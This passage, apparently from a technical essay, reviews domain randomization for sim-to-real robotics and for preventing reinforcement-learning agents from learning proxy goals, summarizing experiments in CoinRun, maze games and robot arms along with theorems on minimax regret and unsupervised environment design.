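Physical knowledge rarely produces a finished list. Valassakis and colleagues complain that published successes understate the engineering behind them, often giving only the final settings, and they describe their own process in three stages:

1. They guessed a range for each parameter from prior knowledge and from how the simulation looked.
2. They wrote a simple fixed controller for each task, ran it several times on the real arm and in the randomized simulator, and adjusted the ranges until the simulated paths varied about as much as the real ones.
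3. They trained policies, tested them on the real arm and, where necessary, changed the ranges and trained again. They allowed themselves at most two rounds of this.

The work took several days. Some combinations of parameters made the simulator behave so badly that learning suffered, and the effect of each parameter depended on the values of all the others. Some parameters had meanings specific to the simulator's internals, so knowledge of the physical world didn't help to set them.

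They compared this with a much cruder method, which leaves the simulator's parameters unchanged and applies small random forces to everything. It has only 7 to 13 ranges, which took a few hours to set. The table gives success rates on the real arm for policies that act on only the latest observation.

| Training in simulation | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 19% | 19% | 0% |
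| Randomized simulator parameters | 62% | 33% | 0% |
| Random forces | 86% | 81% | 14% |
| Random forces, observation noise and delays | 71% | 38% | 0% |

In simulation, the policies trained without randomization had succeeded every time. The samples are small, with 21 real attempts per policy in reaching and pushing and seven in sliding. The policy trained on randomized parameters also never dropped the object in sliding, whereas the one trained with random forces dropped it in 57% of attempts. Valassakis and colleagues see no clear overall winner, but they conclude that, with limited tuning, randomizing the long list of parameters did no better than applying random forces, and that each added parameter requires more tuning.

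Applying random forces comes about as close as anything to a design that doesn't depend on predicting failures, because the designer doesn't have to say which physical property the simulator gets wrong. But the method has the same limit as the random moves in CoinRun. It changes how things move but not what earns the reward, so it can make a policy more robust without making its goal any more definite.

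### How much the choice affects transfer

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, treat the choice of distribution as something to optimize. They observe that earlier work set it by hand, presumably from domain knowledge and trial and error, and then kept it fixed. Let $\phi$ stand for the numbers that define the training distribution $p_\phi$. They look for the $\phi$ whose trained policy does best in the real environment, $\xi_{\text{real}}$:

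$$\max_{\phi} J(\theta^*(\phi), \xi_{\text{real}}) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p_\phi}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

The inner problem is ordinary domain randomization. The outer problem is a search that trains a policy under some $\phi$, tests that policy in the real environment, and uses the score to choose the next $\phi$.

They trained two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker, in one physics simulator and tested them in a second, which stood in for the real environment. They randomized the masses and damping of the robot's parts and the strength of gravity, a total of 9 numbers for Hopper and 15 for Walker. Compared with the starting distribution, the optimized distribution raised performance by an average of 102% for Hopper and 80% for Walker. The smallest improvements among the five repetitions were 28% for Hopper and 19% for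 Walker.

The same list of factors can produce much better or worse policies depending on the distribution chosen for each factor. The experiment by Vuong and colleagues is weaker evidence against human judgement. Their starting distribution used the first simulator's own values as averages and gave every parameter a variance of 1, a default they picked because it needed no domain knowledge. An experienced engineer would probably not have chosen it, since a variance of 1 means something different for gravity than for the damping of a joint. They also did not test on a physical robot.

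The search also can't add a factor missing from the list, though it can narrow a listed factor until it hardly varies. It learns only from the return in the real environment, so it can work without identifying what the policy is doing wrong, but it can correct only mistakes that lower that return. If every trial in the "real" CoinRun had the coin at the far right, a policy that always ran to the right would score perfectly, and the return wouldn't indicate that anything needed to change.

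*Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* compared 20 randomization settings for a robot arm that had to grasp and lift a small cube, with three policies trained under each. The settings differed only in visual factors, such as whether new textures replaced the old ones completely or altered them slightly. On the real arm, the 60 policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 92% and averaged 30%. Some of that spread comes from chance differences between training runs rather than from the settings.

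Testing all 60 policies twice took about 130 hours of robot time, so the paper proposes a way to rank them with less. It multiplies two scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One is the policy's performance in simulated scenes held back from training. The other measures how closely the activity inside the policy's network on photographs of the real scene resembles its activity during training, and a hundred photographs were enough to compute it. In 87% of comparisons, the combined score matched the real-world ranking better than the simulation score alone did.

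This way of choosing between lists uses photographs of the deployment setting and doesn't require anyone to watch a policy fail. But it looks for scenes to which a policy responds differently than it did in training, and an agent with a wrong goal may not respond differently at all. For example, if CoinRun's agent had learned to ignore the coin, it might respond to pictures of levels with the coin halfway along much as it did to the training levels, and so get a reassuring score because of that fault.

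### A shorter list for a bicycle robot

In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026) trained a two-wheeled robot in simulation to race down a mountain-bike trail in Zurich. They randomized the ground's friction, the robot's mass and centre of mass, its joint friction, and its starting height, tilt and speed, and they pushed it at random intervals. Their list was substantially shorter than the one in an earlier paper on the same robot, but the ranges were wider. They preferred this because it made tuning more manageable and let them try changes faster.

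Jenelten and colleagues also found no clear benefit from randomizing actuator gains, the settings that determine how strongly a motor responds to an error in position or speed. A physically minded designer would include these gains almost automatically, and Valassakis and colleagues did randomize them. The finding is informal, since Jenelten and colleagues publish no comparison with and without this randomization. They also shortened the list of factors and widened the ranges together, so it's unclear which change helped.

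They could not have judged their list of factors to randomize from simulation alone. On the real robot, policies trained without randomization vibrated so strongly that the robot fell over at once. Yet in simulation, a policy trained without randomization or noise survived 95% of runs on the easiest terrain and 88% on the hardest, while a comparable policy trained with randomization survived 94% and 78%.

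Some of their entries came from close observation of the robot's equipment. The policy relies on a map in which a camera system labels each patch of ground as trail or not trail. During development, that system tended to mislabel isolated points at the edges of the trail, omit whole blocks where something obstructed the view, and make more mistakes further away. Jenelten and colleagues reproduced each pattern in training. They flipped 4% of labels at random, erased a block of rows with 20% probability, and flipped trail labels at a rate that rose from zero nearby to 20% in the furthest row. They set these numbers by judgement and did not test the three kinds of noise separately.

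Even so, the trail changed within about two weeks in a way the camera system was not prepared for. On 8 April, the robot's median run on the lower trail was 77 metres. By 24 April, the trees had new leaves and the grasses were in flower. The camera system marked 12% of the ground the robot drove over as impassable, up from 3%, and the median run fell to 25 metres. The team recorded new footage, retrained part of the camera system, and added a step that filled gaps in the map. Anyone could have predicted, without knowing anything about neural networks, that a trail looks different in late spring, so a designer can know all she needs to about deployment and still not think to use it.

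### When a repair becomes failure-targeted

Domain randomization does not always depend on knowing how a policy fails, even though nearly everyone adjusts the list of factors after trying it on a real robot. Some of that experience is about the equipment instead. Valassakis and colleagues learned about the real arm by running a fixed controller on it and matching the simulator to its movements, before any policy had been trained. The camera noise for the bicycle robot is similar. It came from watching a component make mistakes, but the component was equipment that the policy would have to use, so the mistakes were not the policy's own.

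The search by Vuong and colleagues uses the policy's failures, but only as scores. Jenelten and colleagues likewise widened their ranges slightly before their last day of testing. A designer can respond to a bad score by varying everything more, without a theory of what went wrong. She loses part of the advantage of a failure-agnostic method, because she has to let the agent fail somewhere first, but she still hasn't countered any particular proxy.

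A design change is failure-targeted when it rests on a belief about what the policy is doing. For example, the bicycle team wanted their robot to jump a gap in an indoor obstacle course. In simulation it would mostly have learned to roll through the gap instead, so they put a beam in the way, which no one would do just to add variety. Moving the coin after watching an agent run past it is the same kind of change.

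Designers could often have added an entry either in response to a failure or for a reason they knew beforehand. For example, after the crash into a glass door in Sadeghi and Levine's experiment, somebody might add glass doors to the simulated hallways. The crash would have prompted the addition, although anyone could have justified it beforehand by pointing out that buildings have glass doors. That reason is enough to put glass doors on the next project's list. But whether designers can manage without foresight depends on how they actually found the entry, and here they would have found it by crashing.

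The standard randomization options in a simulator reflect years of failures with other people's robots, so a newcomer who turns them all on benefits from failures she has never heard of. She doesn't have to predict any failures herself, but the field built the list from failures it had already seen. Most of these were easy to notice, such as robots shaking, slipping or dropping things. A policy that competently pursues the wrong goal shows no such sign until someone places it in a situation where the wrong goal and the intended one call for different behavior. Trial and error has therefore probably produced fewer options that bear on goals than on friction.

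### Asking a language model for the list

A designer can also delegate the choice of factors to a language model. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had one write both the reward functions and the randomization settings for robots trained in simulation. They reported results competitive with human-designed settings for four-legged walking and for handling objects with a robot hand. Because the model also wrote the reward functions, the comparison doesn't measure the quality of its randomization choices alone.

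A list of this kind still depends on human foresight. A language model learns from text that includes robotics papers, simulator manuals and accounts of what went wrong, so its suggestion to vary friction may come from the same experience that shaped a simulator's menu of parameters. The people who write the prompt also decide which parameters to offer. If they offer only masses and friction coefficients, the model will not suggest moving the target.

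For the same reason, CoinRun is no longer a fair test. A current model that recommended moving the coin might be recalling a well-known failure. A better test would give the model the rules and level generator of a newly invented game, but no training results, and compare the factors it lists with the proxies that agents then learn. Success would be good evidence that someone can find the right factors without having seen that particular failure. It would not show that the model did so without general ideas about how agents fail, because such ideas appear throughout its training text.

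A model does have one practical advantage in that it can keep proposing changes to a level for as long as a person is willing to judge whether success would still mean the same thing after each change.

### Drawing up a list and recording the reasons

These cases suggest a procedure that relies on knowledge of the goal and of deployment before it turns to failures.

1. Write down in one sentence what counts as success, leaving out where and how it normally happens. For CoinRun this would be "the character touches the coin".
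2. For each thing in the sentence, ask what could change without changing success, such as its position, number, colour or size. Include the things an agent needs on the way, such as keys, and ask about relations between things as well as the things themselves. The ratio of keys to chests would come up here, if anywhere.
3. Read the level generator and write down everything that it holds constant. Then generate a few thousand levels and check which quantities rise and fall together, because two factors can both vary and still be tied to each other.
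4. Add whatever may differ in deployment, using measurements, photographs, the simulator's menu and the calendar.
5. Check that the reward is still correct after each change. If a change alters what should count as success, leave it out or change the reward with it.
6. Record the reason for each entry, where the idea came from, and whether anyone had seen an agent fail first. Do the same for factors that you considered and left out.

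The third step is the most mechanical and would have identified the coin's position, which is constant in the generator. But it is easy to design a procedure that catches known cases, and this one is unproven. The second step also has no natural end. It is sensible to start with whatever is close to the reward in every level, since a proxy must accompany success to be rewarded.

Here is how some of the choices described above might look in such a record.

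| Factor | Decision | Reason | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the coin | Vary | Touching it counts as success anywhere | Knowledge of the goal |
| Friction of the trail | Vary | It changes with the condition of the ground | Knowledge of deployment |
| Errors in the trail map | Vary | The camera system made such errors during development | Knowledge of deployment |
| The bicycle's starting speed | Vary | The robot learns to ride forward sooner | Convenience in training |
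| Actuator gains | Leave out | They brought no clear benefit on the real robot | Trial and error |
| Beam in the gap | Add, without randomizing | The robot would otherwise roll through | Knowledge of the failure |
| Goal position on the sliding plate | Keep fixed | One position is easier to learn | Convenience in training |

A list of randomized parameters would leave out the last row, because that factor was held fixed. But the row may be the most useful one to someone who later reuses the training set-up for a plate with several goals. She can see from it that the policy has never had to slide an object anywhere else, and that the goal was kept in one place only to save training time.

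## How often and how widely to vary each factor

A designer may randomize a factor too rarely, or over too narrow a range, to change what the agent learns. When moving the coin, for example, the designer has to choose how many levels to move it in and how far from the right-hand end it can go. In several experiments, researchers varied either the frequency or the range and checked which goal the agent then pursued.

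### Small changes in CoinRun, larger ones in mazes

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly instead of at the end. They counted runs in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end separately from runs in which it died or got stuck, because only the first kind suggests a wrong goal. Runs of that kind became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, and larger shares reduced them further. If they used their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% was about 2,000 levels.

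Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, placing the coin at random within a stretch at the right-hand end of the level and varying the length of that stretch. An agent trained with the coin fixed at the end earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it collected coins only by accident. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

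This 20% is a distance, while the 2% in the other experiment is a share of levels, so the two aren't comparable. Shah and colleagues moved the coin in steps of a tenth of the level's length, which allows three positions within that 20%, so the coin was away from the end in about two thirds of the levels. A short range can therefore be enough if the coin moves often, and rare moves can be enough if the coin can go anywhere. Neither experiment tested moves that were both rare and short.

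Mazes seem to need more variation. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region from size 1, where the cheese never moved, to size 16. Agents got better at finding cheese anywhere in the maze as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is probably because a slightly larger region rules out "go to the corner" but not the broader proxy "go to the upper right, then look for the cheese", which works in every one of these training mazes. Too few varied levels can't be the reason, because the cheese is seldom in the corner itself once the region has more than a few squares.

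CoinRun may need less randomization than the maze because of its layout. The character passes close to most coins, so it mainly has to learn to pick up the ones it meets, whereas a mouse in a maze has to choose the right direction from the start. But the two CoinRun experiments also used different learning algorithms, and only Shah and colleagues' agents had a memory, so it's hard to say how much the layout matters.

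The most systematic measurements come from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who built three mazes on a 13-by-13 grid. For each maze, they wrote one generator for ordinary levels and another for mostly distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward. They trained agents on mixtures with 0.001% to 10% distinguishing levels, and also at 0% and 100%. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which plain domain randomization began to produce the intended goal.

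| Maze | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | 1% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels they went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use, so they were competent but had the wrong goal.

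Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents from Cheese in the Corner, each in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Agents trained with more distinguishing levels found the cheese in more of these places, but some failed to collect it from particular squares, which an average score can hide.

The length of training attempts can matter in the same way. In a grid game by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields nearly always makes sense then. In longer attempts, agents trained on attempts of 25 steps kept collecting shields after they had destroyed the monsters, and ate fewer apples. Agents trained on attempts of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200. Few designers would think to randomize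 the length of an attempt, but here it determined whether the agent ever saw a world without monsters.

### How a proxy can survive training

Domain randomization maximizes average return, so training can leave a failure uncorrected if it is rare enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this for returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing, with the rest non-distinguishing, and suppose training may end with any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, at least one of these acceptable policies pursues the proxy in every level.

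The proof takes a policy that always does what is best for the proxy. In a non-distinguishing level, that is also best for the intended goal, so the policy loses nothing. In a distinguishing level it can lose at most 1, because returns are never higher than 1 or lower than 0. Its average loss in training is therefore at most

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot 0 + \alpha \cdot 1 = \alpha \leq \varepsilon$$

Suppose that 1% of the training levels are distinguishing and that a policy counts as near-optimal if its average loss is at most 0.02. A policy that loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the rest has an average loss of at most 0.01, so it counts as near-optimal.

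The loss can be much larger in deployment. If a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing and the agent loses more than $C$ in each by pursuing the proxy, its average loss is more than $\beta C$. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$, an agent that lost at most 1% in training loses more than 72% in deployment.

$\varepsilon$ depends on the algorithm, the network and how long the designer can train, so she doesn't choose it, and she may not be able to see it in the training scores. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of ordinary levels, so even a perfect agent fails in those levels. A designer who saw only the average score could easily overlook another 1% of failures.

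Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave inductive biases out of their theorem, so it shows only that the agent could learn a wrong goal when distinguishing levels are rare, not that it will.

Milder mistakes must occur more often in training to be reliably rejected, so $\alpha$ may need to be well above $\varepsilon$. If a policy loses more than $C$ in every distinguishing level, its average loss is more than $\alpha C$, so training is certain to reject it only once $\alpha C$ is at least $\varepsilon$. With a tolerance of 2% and a proxy that loses only a quarter of the possible return, $\alpha$ must be at least 8%.

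### Why the thresholds differ

No formula predicts the share that a new game would need, though several things probably affect it.

How many distinguishing levels training needs depends partly on how conspicuous the proxy is. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked the dish, the proxy, on six identical grids in their main experiments to make it more prominent. When they marked it on only one, agents were fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Marking it on more grids made plain randomization much more likely to produce the wrong goal. The 1% threshold therefore depends partly on the choice to use six grids for the dish.

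The amount of reward an agent loses by making the mistake may matter too. In Cheese on a Dish, reaching the dish ends the attempt, so an agent that goes for it can't collect the cheese elsewhere. In Keys and Chests, an agent that gathers too many keys can often still open the chests afterwards, and then it loses reward only through delay. Each step makes a chest worth 0.1% less to the training algorithm, so a 20-step detour reduces a chest's value by about 2%. This small loss might explain why Keys and Chests needed more distinguishing levels, although nobody has tested this. The same explanation doesn't work for Cheese in the Corner, where an agent that waits in the corner can lose all its reward. The proxy may be easy to learn there because the corner is always in the same place.

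Training time makes some difference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on Cheese on a Dish for up to 1.5 billion steps instead of the usual 200 million. When 0.1% of levels were distinguishing, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish. The further the share fell below 0.1%, the less the extra training helped. This roughly fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$.

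The number of different distinguishing levels seems to matter less than one might expect. In Cheese in the Corner, an agent met roughly 1.5 million mazes during training. When 1% of them were distinguishing, it met about 15,000 distinguishing mazes, which was too few. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement in CoinRun from about 2,000 distinguishing levels, although their agents met the same levels repeatedly.

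Varying a factor more widely also doesn't necessarily make up for varying it too rarely. In another version of Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues limited how far from the corner the cheese could be in the distinguishing levels. Plain randomization did badly under every limit, even when the cheese could be anywhere, presumably because the distinguishing levels were still too rare.

The percentages may differ partly because the researchers defined success differently. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues reported a great improvement at 2% and further gains at larger shares, but they did not test smaller ones, so 2% isn't a threshold in the same sense as the 10% in the mazes. All these results come from small games and fairly small networks, and there is little reason to expect 1% or 10% to hold for a robot or a much larger network.

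The researchers could measure the share of levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy because they knew the proxy. A designer who randomizes without predicting failures can count how often the coin moves, but she can't check whether 10% of levels distinguish the goal from a proxy she hasn't thought of.

### When several factors have to change together

A designer who suspects a particular proxy can choose what share of levels distinguish it from the intended goal. If she thinks the agent might learn to run to the right, she can move the coin in half of the levels or in all of them, so the low thresholds hardly matter to her. They matter much more to a designer who varies many things without a particular proxy in mind, because she gets whatever share her generator happens to produce.

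Suppose that her generator has ten independent factors, each with two equally likely values, and that the proxy and the goal call for different behaviour only under one particular combination of all ten. The share of distinguishing levels is then

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024} \approx 0.1\%$$

This rate is a hundredth of what two of the mazes needed and a tenth of what the third needed. Only about 98 of 100,000 levels would be distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained on 256 mazes at a time, so only about one batch in four would contain a distinguishing maze. With a tolerance of 2%, the theorem applies easily, so an agent that pursued the proxy everywhere would count as near-optimal.

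The share falls quickly even with fewer factors. Three evenly split factors all take their required values in 12.5% of levels, which is above every threshold in the table, but with seven factors the share drops to 0.8%, which is below all the thresholds.

Varying many factors isn't harmful in itself. If moving the coin is enough to expose the proxy, also varying the wall colour, the enemies and the music does not make moved coins rarer. The share of episodes that expose the proxy drops only when several conditions have to hold together to expose it.

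This can happen with a fairly ordinary proxy. A CoinRun agent might go for anything yellow and otherwise run to the right. It would still collect a yellow coin in the middle of the level or a red coin at the end, and would miss only a red coin placed away from the end. A designer who changed the coin's colour in 10% of levels and, independently, its position in 10% would have reached the highest threshold in the table for each of the two simple proxies. But only 1% of her levels would have both changes and so expose the agent that combines the two proxies.

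A defender of broad variation may often be right that a proxy which fails only when ten conditions coincide is a complicated rule, and that a network would probably learn to pursue the coin first. But a rule can be simple even if the levels that expose it are rare. If a generator put the coin off the main route only when it happened to produce a side tunnel, a ledge and a ladder together, "go right" would still be a simple rule.

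The defender could argue more convincingly that a rare combination does little harm if it is equally rare in deployment, but this works only if the designer knows roughly how common it will be there. The theorem is about deployment in which the failures are no longer rare.

The designer could raise the share by changing several factors together. For example, changing all ten in half of the levels and none in the rest would raise it to half. But the coin would then always be red when it moved, so training could no longer separate a proxy based on colour from one based on position. Mixing these levels with independently varied ones would keep the full combination fairly common and still include levels that separate the two proxies. Alternatively, an algorithm could search for the rare levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that an algorithm favouring levels where the agent falls far short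 usually needed a smaller initial share in the same mazes.

### What wide ranges cost

When varying a factor, it is safer to add new values to the usual ones than to replace them. For some factors, replacing them does little harm. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained only on mazes with the cheese anywhere still did well when it was in the corner, since random placement sometimes put it there or nearby. In Keys and Chests, however, agents trained only on mazes with many keys and few chests did poorly when keys were scarce, since a maze with ten keys never resembles one with three.

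Varying physical factors tends to do more harm to learning and performance. Valassakis and colleagues found that some combinations of settings hampered learning, and randomization seems to have made Jenelten and colleagues' bicycle robot less successful on hard terrain in simulation.

One reason for this loss in performance is that an agent may have to act before it knows which environment it is in. Suppose that a walking robot can't see how slippery the floor is. A fast gait earns 10 on a floor with good grip and −10 on a slippery one, while a slow gait earns 6 on both. If 10% of training floors are slippery, the fast gait averages 8, which beats the slow gait. If the designer makes 30% slippery, the fast gait averages only 4, so the robot learns to walk slowly. It will then walk slowly in a building where every floor has good grip, earning 6 when it could have earned 10. The training has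 worked correctly, since the slow gait is best on average across the training floors when the robot can't tell them apart.

A robot with memory could do better. It could take a few careful steps, notice whether its feet slid, and then choose a gait. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, analyse this situation mathematically. In their model, each attempt takes place in one of $M$ environments, drawn at random, and the agent isn't told which. The real world is one of the $M$. They assume that training finds the policy with the best average return, and ask how much less that policy earns in the real world than the best policy for the real world would. If an attempt lasts $H$ steps, this gap is at most of the order of

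$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

$D$ limits how long the agent needs, on average, to get from any situation to any other.

Ignoring the logarithm, the bound grows with the square root of $H$. If an attempt lasts a hundred times as long, the bound on the total loss is only about ten times as large, so the bound on the average loss per step shrinks. The growth is this slow because an agent with memory can work out what kind of environment it is in and then behave accordingly. Without memory, the loss can grow in proportion to $H$ in the worst case, because the agent may make the same mistake at every step.

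The bound also grows with $M$, so each additional environment weakens the guarantee. Some of this growth is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues prove that for any policy, even one with memory, there are sets of $M$ environments in which the gap is at least on the order of $\sqrt{DMH}$.

Part of their proof explains why adding environments can hurt. Suppose some policy falls at most 0.02 short of the best possible return in each of 20 environments. The policy that training finds has the best average return, so its average shortfall can't be more than 0.02 either. But its total shortfall could all come from one environment, where it would be $20 \times 0.02 = 0.4$, and that environment could be the real one. A proxy persists in rare levels for the same reason, since the average gives those levels little weight.

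For continuous factors such as friction, Chen and colleagues replace $M$ with the probability of drawing an environment close to the real one, and they divide the main part of their bound by this probability. Doubling the range of one evenly distributed factor roughly halves the probability. Doubling the ranges of five independent factors divides it by 32, which makes that part of the bound 32 times as large if nothing else changes. The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so an actual robot may lose much less. Keeping every range small doesn't avoid the problem, because a range that is too narrow may leave out the real world altogether.

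Memory also helps only if the agent can recover from its early mistakes. If there are states the agent can't leave, $D$ has no limit, and Chen and colleagues show that the loss can grow in proportion to $H$ even for the policy that does best on average. A robot that can only find out whether a floor is slippery by stepping onto it may fall before it learns anything.

Randomization makes an agent more cautious and more dependent on memory mainly when the varied factors are hidden. An agent can usually see the position of the coin or the cheese, so it can respond without memory, as the agents of Langosco and colleagues did. Varying such factors widely should therefore have fewer drawbacks than varying friction or mass. Hidden factors can also affect the goal an agent learns, because they give it a reason to look for clues. In the coloured-spheres game of Shah and colleagues, for example, the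 correct order was new and hidden in each attempt, so the agent had a reason to follow its partner.

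## Letting an algorithm search for informative levels

If a designer draws levels from a fixed distribution, the share that exposes a wrong goal is fixed too. Several methods instead change the distribution during training, based on measurements of how the agent is doing. Some of these methods can make rare levels that expose a wrong goal common, without anyone having identified that goal.

### Widening ranges and seeking changes in behaviour

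In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand entirely in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. Its earlier work with the hand had required a lot of manual tuning and repeated checks on the real robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes a replacement called automatic domain randomization, which sets the ranges as follows:

1. Every factor starts at a single value based on measurements of the real robot, so the policy first trains in just one environment.
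2. The algorithm picks a factor at random and sets it to one end of its current range, while drawing the other factors from their ranges as usual.
3. It records how well the policy does there. Once it has enough results, it averages them. If the average reaches a high threshold, it moves that end of the range outwards by a fixed step. If the average falls to a low threshold, it moves that end inwards.

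In between, the policy trains on environments drawn from the whole distribution. The designer no longer sets the ranges but still chooses the factors, the starting values, the thresholds and the step size.

This works well for skills, but it could respond unhelpfully to a wrong goal. Suppose the algorithm randomizes the coin's position in CoinRun, starting at the right-hand end. The range grows to the left as long as the agent collects coins at its left limit. An agent that only runs right will eventually start missing them. If it misses enough, the algorithm treats those positions as too hard and moves the coin back towards the end, where running right works. Training within the range might still teach the agent to seek the coin, as it did for Shah and colleagues' agents, whose coins stayed in the rightmost fifth of the level. But the method removes the levels in which the agent fails, and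 only those levels can reveal a wrong goal.

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, instead look for settings that give the agent trouble. They first showed that training on such settings can work better than training on an even mixture. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, they varied the strength of the main engine from 8 to 20, with weaker engines making landing harder. An agent trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better across the whole range than one trained on all strengths equally.

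Since designers rarely know in advance which settings are hard, Mehta and colleagues train a second program, the sampler, to find them. Another network, the discriminator, receives a record of one attempt and classifies it as coming from a standard reference environment or a randomized one. The sampler earns reward when the discriminator classifies correctly, which means that the same policy acted differently in the two environments. In LunarLander, the sampler chose settings roughly evenly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the agent could handle them, and then moved to weak ones. The designer still provides the factors to randomize, their limits, and the reference environment.

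This method, too, could miss a wrong goal. An agent that runs right wherever the coin is makes much the same movements in every level, so a discriminator given only those movements would not reward the sampler for moving the coin. If the discriminator were also given the coin's position, it could recognize a changed level from that alone, and the sampler would earn its reward whether or not the agent had learned to fetch coins.

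### Regret and Theorem 2

What makes a level with a moved coin informative is that the agent could have earned more there than it did. Regret measures exactly this. In the notation used above for returns, the regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\xi$ is

$$G^R(\pi; \xi) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi'; \xi) - V^R(\pi; \xi)$$

An agent has high regret if it runs past a coin it could have collected, but no regret if it fails in a level where the coin is walled off, because no agent could have done better there.

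In 2020, Michael Dennis and others proposed training an agent against an adversary, an algorithm that picks levels with high regret. They called the general approach unsupervised environment design. Ordinary domain randomization is the special case in which the adversary gets the same reward for every level and picks at random.

A simpler adversary would pick the levels where the agent gets the least reward, but it would mostly find impossible ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner. For most training mixtures, mazes in which the mouse cannot reach the cheese came to make up about 80% of the adversary's collection, compared with 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents did not become competent even in ordinary mazes.

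With regret as the measure, the ideal outcome of the contest is a policy whose worst case is as good as possible. This is the minimax expected regret objective:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi; \Lambda)$$

$\Lambda$ can be any distribution over the levels in the designer's level space, and $G^R(\pi; \Lambda)$ is the average regret of policy $\pi$ under it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its average return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, whatever the distribution of levels there.

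The proof takes one line:

$$G^R(\pi; \Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \;\leq\; \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi; \Lambda) \;\leq\; \min_{\pi'} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi'; \Lambda) + \varepsilon \;=\; \varepsilon$$

The first inequality holds because the deployment distribution is one the adversary could have chosen, so it can't be worse for the agent than the worst one. The second restates the assumption that training came within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. The minimum is zero because the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy could act optimally in every level and have no regret.

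The theorem mentions a proxy goal because it is part of the setting that Abdel Sadek and colleagues define, but the proof doesn't use it. The argument therefore covers proxies nobody has thought of, as well as failures unrelated to goals, such as falling into a pit. The proof doesn't use the share of distinguishing levels in training either. If that share is 1% and the tolerance is 0.02, an agent that loses 0.8 in each distinguishing level still passes on average return, but its worst-case regret is at least 0.8, which is 40 times the tolerance.

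Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. A policy that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under every distribution of levels also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax objective. If the adversary is imperfect but always finds a distribution within $\eta$ of the worst, the guarantee weakens only to $\varepsilon + \eta$.

The guarantee can become useless when the agent cannot see everything. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The reward is at the end of the left arm in one and the right arm in the other, and the agent earns 1 for choosing correctly and -1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do is guess, which earns 0 on average and leaves a regret of 1 that no training can remove. Suppose there are also ordinary mazes, easy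 to tell apart from these, in which reaching the goal earns 0.9. Regret in the ordinary mazes never exceeds 0.9, so the adversary keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes and the agent may never learn the others.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues have a version of their theorem for such cases, which adds to $\varepsilon$ the gap between the unavoidable regret in the worst levels and in deployment. If deployment consists of ordinary mazes, the gap in this example is 1. Any agent can come within 1 of a best return of 0.9, so an agent that had learned a wrong goal in the ordinary mazes would still satisfy the bound. Beukman and colleagues propose a remedy in which the agent keeps its behaviour in the levels with the highest regret and the adversary then starts again on the remaining levels. They describe their algorithm as a proof of concept.

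### Level replay, ACCEL and two ways to estimate regret

Real adversaries only approximate the ideal one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two. The simpler is a version of prioritized level replay, which keeps a buffer of up to 4,096 levels and alternates between two activities:

1. It draws a batch of new levels from the ordinary generator, runs the agent in them without training it, and estimates the agent's regret in each. Levels with high enough regret replace the lowest-scoring ones in the buffer.
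2. It draws levels from the buffer, favouring those with high regret and those it hasn't used recently. The agent trains on these levels, and the algorithm updates their scores.

About one in three rounds was of the second type. Level replay requires no knowledge of the game beyond a generator, but it can only repeat levels the generator has already produced.

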